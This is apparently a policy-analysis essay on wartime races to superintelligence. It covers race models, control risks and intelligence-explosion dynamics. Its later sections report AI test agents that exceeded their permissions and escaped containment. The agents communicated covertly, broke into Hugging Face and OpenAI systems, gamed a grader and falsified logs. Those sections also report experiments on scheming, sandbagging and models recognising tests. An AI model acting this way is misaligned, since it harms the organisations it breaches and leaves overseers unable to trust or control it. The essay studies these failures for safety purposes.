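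Both reasons apply in a war over superintelligence. The governments are already enemies, and each expects that defeat would leave it at the other's mercy. Enmity might still stay below 1. The physicist Arthur Compton, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity with the first atomic test. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. Including them would make little difference in the two-team game, because the loser has already dropped every precaution at an enmity of 1. With a lead of 0.2, the winner's safety would stay at 20 percent.

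Conflict also affects the lead. A race under threat is likely to be close, so it combines high enmity with a small lead, the worst case in the formula. A war that cripples the rival's project widens the lead instead. If bombing increases the lead from 0.2 to 0.8, the winner's safety rises to 80 percent even with an enmity of 1. But the formula leaves out any damage to the winner's own laboratories, and it assumes that the winner knows how far it has set its rival back.

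### What each side knows

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: teams know nobody's capability, including their own; they know only their own; or they know everyone's. In the first situation, a small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds a risk ε of disaster if the team wins, which happens half the time with two teams. The gain and the cost balance when s = μ/(2e). In the second situation, a team with capability x chooses a safety of x/(1 + e), so weaker teams take more risk. In both situations, safety is again capped at 1.

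The next table shows the average chance of disaster under their formulas for two teams. The higher μ is, the more capability matters relative to cutting corners in deciding who wins.

| Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

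Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead has less reason to gamble. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the other conditions. When teams know only their own, the winner takes a large risk only if it is weak, which requires every team to be weak. When they know everyone's, the winner takes a large risk whenever the runner-up is close behind, even if both are strong.

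More competitors usually increase the chance of disaster. With an enmity of 1, a μ of 1 and full information, it rises from 67 percent with two teams to 83 percent with five. Governments could reduce the number of teams by merging allied projects. But Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, though few of them would be serious contenders in a race between great powers.

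### When information or a larger lead helps

In the original game, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck. If one state's score is higher by d, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a score advantage of 0.1, a state wins 62 percent of the time if m is 5, 73 percent if it is 10, and 99 percent if it is 50. Decisiveness in this sense is different from a decisive military advantage. It measures how reliably the better performer finishes first, while the value of finishing first is part of enmity.

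More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In one example with an enmity of 0.9, letting both states know each other's capabilities is safer when decisiveness (m) is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. Early research tends to be less decisive, because nobody knows which approach will work. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the United States committed huge sums to building a bomb. Openness may therefore help most when the finish is still years away, but governments feel less need to agree on it then.

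Two Cold War episodes illustrate how information about a rival can slow a race or speed it up. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own intercontinental missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented much of that rush. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957, by contrast, revealed a close race, and Eisenhower, who had not made speed a priority, now did so. A US satellite launch failed that December, and another succeeded early in 1958. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it.

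Two extensions of the model make the outlook worse for the winner. If the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster, both sides invest less in safety, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. This fits a close race to superintelligence, in which the loser also has a nearly finished system. If democracies care more than autocracies about avoiding a disaster, a democracy will still take fewer precautions when competing with an autocracy than with another democracy, because it has to respond when the autocracy cuts corners.

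A larger lead doesn't always reduce the danger either. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, two states learn about a technology over time. At each stage they can wait, deploy the most powerful version they can build, or deploy a less powerful version that they understand better. A state that is hopelessly behind usually gives up, which is safe. But if enmity is high and the lagging state is not too far behind, it may gamble on a version it barely understands, and the leader may take more risks in response. The danger can fall if the lagging state catches up, because it no longer needs to gamble.

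Unlike in the earlier formula, a larger lead can hurt here, because the loser's gamble can succeed by luck or cause a disaster for everyone. An adviser should therefore ask whether the lead is large enough to make the rival give up, as well as how much time it allows for safety. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) finds that a leader can sometimes persuade a laggard to hold back by sharing other discoveries, but when the rewards are high, this works only for some sizes of gap between them.

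Improving safety can backfire if it encourages states to deploy a dangerous system sooner. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version whenever the risk of disaster in each attempt is below about 17 percent. Above about 20 percent, both can hold back while one is still behind. Research that reduced the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore increase the total danger. This is less of a problem when enmity is high, because the states would probably deploy anyway and safer systems would lower the danger.

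### Simulation games

Unlike formal models, which assume that states calculate well, simulation games show what people do when they have to improvise. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising over four years. In the game, teams act as governments and technology companies, and choose what to research, what to deploy and how to treat one another. Races tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements, but these were not always robust. Cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

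The games also suggest why laggards so often attack. Katzke and Futerman quote the paper's explanation that a lagging state will probably feel justified in attacking if no treaty protects its autonomy after a rival deploys transformative AI. A leader that expects such an attack has a reason to deploy before it has finished testing.

Role-play is good at revealing moves and motives that a formal model leaves out, such as the laggard's wish for a guarantee, but it can't show how likely they are. The players don't risk real losses, such as the destruction of a city, and they know the game will soon end. The designers also decide how much speed a team gains by neglecting safety, so the players' haste partly reflects the rules. Running 43 games under similar rules doesn't remove this problem, because every game repeats the same assumptions.

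*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tests a narrower claim in a controlled experiment. Its finding, stated in the title, agrees with what Stafford and colleagues expect of a frustrated laggard. But an idealised race is very different from a cabinet's decision during a war.

### Does safety always slow a state down?

All these models assume that safety puts a competitor at a disadvantage, and critics question this. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the familiar result that rivalry pushes safety below the level best for everyone, but only if alignment slows capability growth. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion listed under *ai arms race*, suggested that developers might need some safety for their systems to work well in the real world. For example, drones that attack an army's own troops are of no use to it.

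Racing might help safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, describe the argument that alignment researchers need advanced systems to study, and that such systems could do some of the research. If so, slower AI development would also slow alignment research, and a race would reduce safety by less than it does in the models.

These points are strongest for failures that appear in ordinary use. A general will notice if a planning system reports enemy divisions that don't exist, and the developers will have to fix the error to keep their customer. They have much less reason to spend months looking for a flaw that would appear only after the system had gained more power, because the search delays the project and makes no visible difference to performance. Even if a race produced better research tools, the developers would still need time to use them.

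### Might a frightened state slow down?

A government that believed its own system might destroy it would have a strong reason to be cautious. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a front-runner that fears catastrophe and is likely to win chooses to pause. But the temptation to cut corners on safety is greatest when the two sides are close to even.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that each choose how fast to develop AI. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and the danger depends on how far the leading system is ahead of it. When the companies are tied, both pause if this gap is small but race if it is large. If states behaved the same way, fear would restrain them early in a contest but not later.

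*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is even more pessimistic. In its model, both sides suffer equally from a catastrophe, whichever of them causes it, so the harm cancels out when each compares moving first with waiting. These models differ mainly in what a state expects to happen if it holds back. Fear of a catastrophe will slow a state down if it thinks holding back would make one less likely, but gives it no reason to wait if it thinks its rival would then cause the same catastrophe.

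*Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that three of today's front-runners, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, have voiced support for pacing AI development, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists have signed an open letter asking the American government to back international work on the tools for doing so. But they spoke in peacetime, and a government at war might be much less willing to slow down.

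The Manhattan Project shows how much risk fear may lead people to accept under such pressure. The physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Emery-Xu and colleagues report that he privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. The scientists showed that the danger was improbable, but some stayed worried until after the first test in July 1945. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Yet Daniel Ellsberg, cited by Emery-Xu and colleagues, says the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose. Germany surrendered two months before the test, though the war with Japan continued.

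## Whether a system strong enough to defeat armies would be harder to control

Katzke and Futerman argue that the quality which makes superintelligence worth racing for also makes it dangerous to own. Their argument has four steps:

1. A state races because it expects superintelligence to defeat any rival's armed forces.
2. A system that can defeat any armed forces can also defeat those of the state that built it, so losing control of it would threaten that state's existence.
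3. The advantage has to hold against every rival's AI systems as well as its army, and against coalitions of rivals. A lead that large probably requires an intelligence explosion.
4. An intelligence explosion leaves engineers little time to develop ways of controlling the system, and methods that worked on earlier systems may fail on one that is orders of magnitude more capable.

The points about armies and speed concern, respectively, the severity and the likelihood of a loss of control. They need separate tests because most objections to one don't weaken the other.

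### How a system comes to pursue the wrong goal

Developers may specify the goal wrongly. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Suppose an air-defence command asks its system to minimise the number of enemy missiles that reach the country's cities. The surest method might be to destroy the launchers in peacetime, which would start the war the command hoped to avoid. A capable system might recognise that its commanders don't want this. But as Rendall and colleagues point out, it might still follow the commanders' stated objective rather than the one they meant.

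Training can also go wrong when the stated goal is right. Reinforcement learning, a central training method, rewards a system for what it does, and trainers largely don't know why it acts that way. Suppose a system that runs a drone fleet stops whenever its trainers order a halt. It may have learned to obey halt orders always, or only when the trainers could catch and correct it. Either way, it earns the same reward in every exercise, and the difference appears only once the fleet is out of the trainers' reach.

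A system may also seek power, even without any desire to rule, because power helps with almost any goal. If a navy tells its system to keep a strait open, the system can't do that once someone switches it off, and it could do it better with more ships and access to the enemy's networks. Rendall and colleagues liken this to neorealism, an international relations theory that explains why states with very different aims all seek power. They also cite Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, which found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking of this kind poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

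A state at war has reasons to build its system in ways that make these problems worse. Katzke and Futerman expect it to build a goal-directed system that can act on its own, because those traits are part of the system's military value. The state would probably also train the system to deceive opponents, break into guarded networks and keep working under attack. A misaligned system would need the same skills to escape its operators.

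### When the armed forces run on the system

A system able to overwhelm the great powers' militaries would not necessarily threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. Katzke and Futerman hold that it would "by definition", but enemy armies would face the system together with the factories, missiles, satellites and crews that carry out its plans, and the system might not control these. A misaligned system would command the interceptors it designed if it also aimed and fired them, but not if human crews fired them.

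How bad a failure is therefore depends on how much of its forces a state connects to the system, and a contest gives the state strong reasons to connect nearly all of them. In Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, describes a commander who has to use AI because the enemy does. The system's advice keeps proving good until the commander does little more than click "yes, go ahead".

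Officers in such a state might notice submarines moving without orders. They couldn't trust the satellite pictures or the captains' messages, because both would reach them through the system, which would also carry any order to stop. Cutting the power to its data centres would disable the missile defences too, and a defeated rival might still have warheads and want revenge. If the officers' suspicion were wrong, they would have disarmed their country for nothing. They would be tempted to wait for better evidence, and the delay would help a misaligned system.

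The state could keep some forces off the network, with separate radios and warheads that only human crews can arm. Fearon describes similar precautions against a foreign first strike, and they would leave the government with forces its own system could not simply command. But nuclear weapons deter governments by threatening their cities, and a system with copies in several countries has no cities to lose, so the state might have to bomb data centres at home and abroad to stop it.

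The system could escape the state's control without attacking anyone. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that a misaligned AGI would probably cooperate with people or avoid them rather than subjugate them. The essay considers agents that all have some power over one another, which fits poorly with a system that can defeat everyone. Even if the essay is right, the winning state could be in serious trouble, because a system that stopped taking orders and left people alone would deprive the state of its advantage just after the state had made several enemies.

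### Winning slowly, or with narrower systems

A front-runner might gain a decisive advantage without an intelligence explosion by improving its system steadily for ten years and pulling a little further ahead each year. Its engineers would then have time to test every version. Katzke and Futerman make a sudden leap a condition because they think that, with that much warning, rivals would either keep up or intervene.

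Rivals seem more likely to keep up than to intervene, given the doubts that Rendall and colleagues raise about preventive war. Gradual progress may even be safer for the front-runner, because no single advance looks to rivals like it is worth a war.

The reply is weakest when a state has already crippled its rival's project in a war. Only third parties could then intervene, and the winner might be able to build its system slowly. The winner might still hurry, out of habit or fear, but a decisive advantage would no longer imply fast progress.

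Military power might also come from many narrower systems, each built for one task, such as finding submarines, breaking codes or guiding interceptors. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that AI could become superhuman in fields such as cyber operations and mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, sees the danger in combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He thinks AI tools without this combination could stay under human control and still add to national power.

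A malfunctioning AI tool built only to find submarines could not copy itself abroad or persuade the cabinet to leave it running. It could still cause a catastrophe if it wrongly reported that it had found every enemy submarine and the government launched a disarming strike in response. Such a strike also needs many tools to work together within minutes. If people pass results from one tool to the next, the attack may be too slow. If another AI system coordinates the tools, the state has come close to building the general, autonomous system it meant to avoid. Narrow tools therefore look better suited to wrecking a country's infrastructure than to disarming a nuclear power.

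### Whether progress would explode

Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, explain how software alone could cause an intelligence explosion. Once AI systems do all the research, any gain in their efficiency lets the same chips run more of them, so the next gain comes sooner. But good ideas also become harder to find. The outcome depends on r, roughly the number of times efficiency doubles whenever the total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of historical data by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9.

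Suppose the AI workforce grows in step with efficiency, and the first doubling after full automation takes three months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so doublings get faster if r is above 1 and slower if it is below 1.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | Never |
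| 1 | The same | Never |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 25 months |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 13 months |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 10 months |

Chan and colleagues' own estimate is about a year and a half, if r stays in the estimated range and nothing else interferes. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

Other obstacles may well hinder an intelligence explosion. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and nobody knows whether experiments require proportionally more computing power as AI systems grow. If they do, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. Training a leading system can also take three months or more, and some research tasks may be hard to automate. A war that destroyed chip plants would make the shortage of computing power worse.

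Sceptics doubt that r would be high enough. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) shows that if improving a system gets harder in proportion to its intelligence, growth is at most linear and no explosion follows. Rendall and colleagues suggest that David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) may be among the strongest arguments on this side. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) notes that no system had ever improved itself in a sustained, open-ended way without human help, and that progress had followed the growth in computing power without sudden acceleration.

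The empirical case has weakened since then. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic measured this itself, and people still supervise the work. Chan and colleagues accept that the productivity gains have not yet reached the level an explosion would need, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it. An adviser should treat an intelligence explosion as a serious possibility, though nobody has yet observed one.

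In many models of an intelligence explosion, capability becomes infinite on a particular date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) proves that this can happen only if the time needed for each round of improvement shrinks rapidly towards zero, which Ord considers highly unlikely. But growth can still outpace any exponential. Suppose a system starts with a capability of 1, in arbitrary units, and each round adds the square of its current capability. If every round takes three months, its capability rises to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 within a year, but it never becomes infinite.

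*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for growth to infinite capability. It uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that AI keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour or training compute. This distinction matters much less for control than for the mathematics, because engineers could lose their understanding of a system long before its capability approached infinity.

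### Whether faster progress means worse control

Suppose engineers need three months to examine a new system. If progress is ten times as fast as today, then by the time they finish, the newest system will be ahead of the one they examined by two and a half years of progress at today's pace. They can halt development while they work, though a short lead over rivals may not allow it, or they can trust the newest system because an earlier one passed.

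Ord adds that with larger jumps between systems, society could not learn from the harm that moderately powerful ones do. A single misaligned system might also corrupt all its successors. Chan and colleagues expect that as people do less of the research, they will lose the opportunity and the expertise to find problems. Long training runs would at least give engineers regular chances to stop and inspect the system. But if each round brings a bigger jump than the last, as in the step from 42 to 1,806, engineers will learn less and less about the next system from inspecting the current one.

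If AI sped up safety work as much as everything else, the three-month examination would take about nine days and the engineers would lose nothing. The danger therefore depends on how fast safety work moves relative to progress. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence might keep pace with each other in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity, but they call the reliable use of AI to oversee other AI an unsolved problem. Ord expects self-improvement to speed up the sources of risk more than the safeguards, which include deliberation within companies and society's ability to respond. A cabinet still needs time to read and debate a report, however quickly an AI system writes it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that some problems will arrive before AI is good enough to help manage them.

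### Pessimists and optimists

Some people think that attempts to control a superintelligence would almost certainly fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this view in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Aguirre argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make an advanced AI system reliably care about what people value. He compares such a system to a psychopath who knows how he should behave and can act the part when it suits him. He adds that developers can make an AI system more powerful without understanding it any better, whereas engineers must understand flight better to build a better aeroplane. He concludes that AGI would take power rather than give it, so no state could really win the race.

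Pessimists reason in different ways. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, counted 14 chains of reasoning from 12 speakers in which a superintelligence with misaligned goals eliminates humanity. It found only six, from four speakers, in which people cannot control a superintelligence because it is so much more intelligent than they are. The winning state might remove the danger with better training if it comes from bad goals, but training would not be enough if intelligence alone makes a system uncontrollable.

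In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope observed that developers have powers over an AI system that no government has over its citizens. Developers can examine and alter every number inside the system and test it in as many staged situations as they like. Belrose and Pope also expected systems trained on human writing to learn human values before they became capable enough to be dangerous.

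These are real advantages, and Aguirre gives them too little weight. A method of control could still be found in time, even though none exists today. But the advantages shrink as the system becomes more capable than its developers. They can read its billions of numbers without understanding them, and staged tests reveal little if the system can recognise them. The optimists' tools also take time to use, and developers in a close contest have little time.

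### What the military premise adds to the odds

Let f be the chance that progress is explosive, a the chance of losing control if it is, and b the chance if it is not. The overall chance of losing control is

f × a + (1 − f) × b.

If we assume a decisive military advantage, f is higher. In the next table, which uses invented figures, f is 30 percent without that assumption and 90 percent with it.

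| a (explosive progress) | b (slower progress) | Overall chance without the assumption | Overall chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 10% | 13% | 19% |
| 60% | 10% | 25% | 55% |

The result depends mostly on the difference between a and b, which can't be inferred from a system's power to defeat armies. People often treat a system's strength as evidence that its owner will lose control of it, but strength alone doesn't determine how likely that failure is. A missile submarine can destroy a country, yet navies have kept control of theirs for decades. Submarines don't make plans of their own, however, so their record is little reassurance about superintelligence.

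The claim about severity needs much less support because it holds at any speed of progress, provided that the state has given control of its forces to a system that can act against it. Even an adviser who expects no intelligence explosion and puts the chance of losing control at 1 percent should therefore ask whether the state could still command its forces with the system switched off. If it could not, losing control may mean losing the state rather than suffering a military setback.

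## What tests, incidents and expert surveys show about control today

A state that cannot command its forces with its AI system switched off has to trust the methods its developers used to align that system. Nobody can test those methods on a superintelligence yet, but developers use earlier versions of them on today's models, and the results from 2025 and 2026 give an adviser some evidence of how well they work.

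An aviation regulator needs more than a record of safe flights to certify a new aircraft, and an adviser can ask the regulator's questions about alignment research. Can developers predict how an AI system will behave in conditions they have not tested? Does it behave in use as it did in trials? Would its operators notice a fault in time to act? Can outsiders check the developer's figures, and will a fix still work in the next model? A company selling a chatbot can manage with weak answers because it can withdraw a faulty one. A winning state that has given its system control of missiles and power stations may not be able to withdraw it.

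### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a command line. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

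About 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave each other messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed these events in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, using about 1,300 records of what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote as they worked. Wijk and Cotra are from METR, which tests AI systems, and Greenblatt is from Redwood Research.

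According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained access to some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They then turned to OpenAI's own network, where by 19 July they had full administrative control of a group of research computers.

No person directed any of this, and the agents seem to have been trying to pass their test. Many had tasks that may have been unsolvable. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed came from this group. The agents soon found a way to produce the flags without breaking into their targets, but they expected an automated grader to read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. They hoped Hugging Face would have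 clues about the grader.

Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the grader, 89 in finding solutions or earlier attempts at the tasks, and 66 in getting credentials or computing resources for general use. An AI model classified the agents, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check its work closely. The agents anticipated a strict grader, but OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so they could have received full marks days earlier.

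In the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents often wrote that the attack lay outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One acknowledged the point and carried on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This reasoning contradicts an early report in Fortune (2026), published in late July, that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". A search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did so. A few agents refused to take part, and another blocked a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this social engineering.

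At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7 percent falsified small parts of it. They were apparently trying to fool the grader, and they rarely wrote about hiding from people.

These agents' only goal was to pass the test, but in pursuing it they acquired credentials, computers and some control over the evidence, much as theories of power-seeking would predict. However, their reasoning concerned the test and one another, not a lasting goal that people stood in the way of.

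The failures were also linked. Among agents that had been using the message board for several hours, about 20 percent were working on the Hugging Face attack before one of them showed that it could succeed. More than 90 percent then joined in. A military that runs thousands of copies of one system therefore can't count on some of them to refuse an improper order, as some officers among thousands might. The average failure rate could stay low for months and then approach 100 percent within hours.

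### How long it went unnoticed

OpenAI's monitoring raised the decisive alarm on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. But the dates in OpenAI's two reports show that some of its staff had seen parts of the problem long before.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note asking other agents for a missing file | |
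| 26 May | Some reached the internet without permission | Around this time, one team saw an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | They gained administrator access to a shared software service | Responders traced an alert to the test and the message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Their heavy use knocked the service out | Staff took it offline, withdrew the agents' access, rebuilt it and resumed testing |
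| 8–10 July | They built a new message board and reached the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | |
| 13–19 July | They took over part of OpenAI's research network | An alert on 19 July led staff to begin stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | | Staff linked the agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face and disclosed it publicly |

Sixty-eight days passed between the first note and the alert that ended the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The failure to act may be more worrying. In June, a monitoring tool detected related activity the day after the agents gained administrator access. Investigators correctly identified the message board but did not think it serious enough to stop a test. The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand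 what the message board meant.

A state at war would be more exposed to this kind of mistake. A company that halts a test loses some days of work, but a state might lose its lead, so the officer on duty would want stronger evidence before halting one. Secrecy would also make it harder for one team to learn what another had seen.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It was a failure of alignment and containment but not yet a loss of control, because OpenAI could still stop the agents once it decided to.

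### How much the missing safeguards explain

OpenAI had run the test without many of the protections its products have, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It later repeated the test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, and found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also estimates that its current monitoring, in which AI models read an agent's written reasoning and flag trouble, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this estimate after studying what the agents had done. Even so, the results are good evidence that the same model can be much safer under ordinary conditions.

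A hundredfold reduction in rule-breaking may not be enough when a project runs many agents. If 10 percent of 20,000 agents would otherwise break the rules, 20 would still break them after the reduction, and one agent's note was enough to start the message board.

The test conditions also resemble a wartime project more than ordinary use. A state that wants to break into enemy networks has to switch off safeguards that block hacking. It will set its agents very hard tasks, some impossible, and give them large budgets and strong reasons to persist. It could still monitor the agents' reasoning, which is probably the protection most worth keeping.

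OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had then reinforced them. Unauthorised communication between agents had also risen, probably because OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams on other tasks. It discovered both trends in retrospect. Among other corrections, it locked away the main model and began rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is broken. It now requires monitoring whenever its strongest models use tools in training or testing. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. These repairs are sensible, but they address the failure that occurred, and OpenAI expects that future incidents may look different.

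### Who can check

OpenAI deserves credit for letting outsiders investigate while its own inquiry was still running. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at its offices, received unredacted records and took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. But OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They could not run the main model, which the company had locked away. They also agreed not to cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, the two questions a winner would most want answered when deciding how far to trust its system. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should answer both, which might take weeks or months.

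The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The computing for this analysis cost about $400,000. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One described a malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have caught a lie.

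Any state with a superintelligence would produce records faster than people could read them, so it would have to rely on AI systems to report on other AI systems. In August 2026 that method let three experts understand a very complex incident in days, but they could not be sure the account was honest.

### Incidents elsewhere

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has had trouble. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. The breaches were partly due to human error in setting up the tests, and a state that rushed its tests would presumably make more such errors.

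Wijk and colleagues add that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, and cite the UK AI Security Institute's report on unsanctioned behaviour during its own cyber testing. Such behaviour is therefore unlikely to be limited to one OpenAI model.

The break-ins happened during security testing, where developers ask models to attack systems, so they are weaker evidence of how often models misbehave when drafting a budget or planning a railway timetable. But the behavior behind the Hugging Face attack began in more ordinary work. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent that had to complete a spreadsheet in May tried to get around the block on internet access. Four days later, another agent could not reach a protein database file it needed and left the first note asking other agents for help.

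### Experiments on deception

Incidents show what can happen, but controlled experiments are better for measuring how often. Researchers say an AI system is "scheming" when it secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a system would try to hide its scheming, so researchers usually measure something simpler.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) tested whether training could reduce covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The project was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. They trained o3 to read and reason about a set of principles against such behaviour before it acted. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from this training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent in the original model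 to 0.4 percent in the trained one.

That is a reduction of more than thirtyfold, and developers can apply the method today. But Schoen and colleagues found that the models often wrote that they were probably being tested. A model took fewer covert actions when the researchers made it more aware of the test, and more when they made it less aware. The researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognizing tests better.

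Hopman and colleagues (2026) looked for scheming in more realistic settings, where an agent could gain something by protecting itself or acquiring resources. They found very little, even when the incentives were strong, and did not think this was because the agents knew they were being tested. They could make scheming much more common by adding instructions that urged the agent to pursue its goals forcefully, but the kinds of instructions developers actually use rarely had this effect. This is probably the best evidence that today's models seldom scheme in ordinary work. It is less reassuring about a military project, because its developers might well write forceful instructions.

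### When a model recognises the test

Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos Preview model in about 2,300 sessions covering about 1,150 scenarios. *Section 4a*, a summary of the results, reports improvements on essentially every measure of safety and alignment, although the model was more aware of being tested than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. *Claude Mythos* (Rathod, 2026) gives the rate of test awareness as 29 percent and reports that the model escaped its test environment and covered its tracks in fewer than one in 100,000 cases.

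How much should test awareness reduce an adviser's confidence? Suppose a model breaks a rule in a share m of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share p of the tests, researchers will measure a rate of

(1 − p) × m.

If the model recognises 29 percent of its tests and commits no violations in those, its true violation rate is about 1.4 times the measured one. This modest correction assumes that the model recognises tests at random. If it recognises 99 percent of the tests in which a violation would be serious, the true rate of serious violations is 100 times the measured one. Which tests the model recognises therefore matters more than how many it recognises overall, and the most dramatic scenarios may well be the easiest to spot.

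Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were being tested and thought about it constantly. They were trying to satisfy the grader they imagined, and had little regard for the people who set the test.

The number of tests also limits what they can rule out. If 2,300 independent sessions turned up no cases of a severe failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 770, at 95 percent confidence. Data from wider use can establish much lower rates. But if a state gave its system ten million tasks a day, even a failure rate of one in 100,000 would mean 100 failures a day. Most of these might be harmless, and monitoring might catch the rest, but the state couldn't assume there would be none.

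### What developers' risk ratings cover

Developers' assessments are much less alarming than the incidents might suggest. In November 2025, Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.5 to be a "broadly well-aligned model, with low rates of undesirable behavior". In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, it judged the overall risk of sabotage to be "very low but not negligible".

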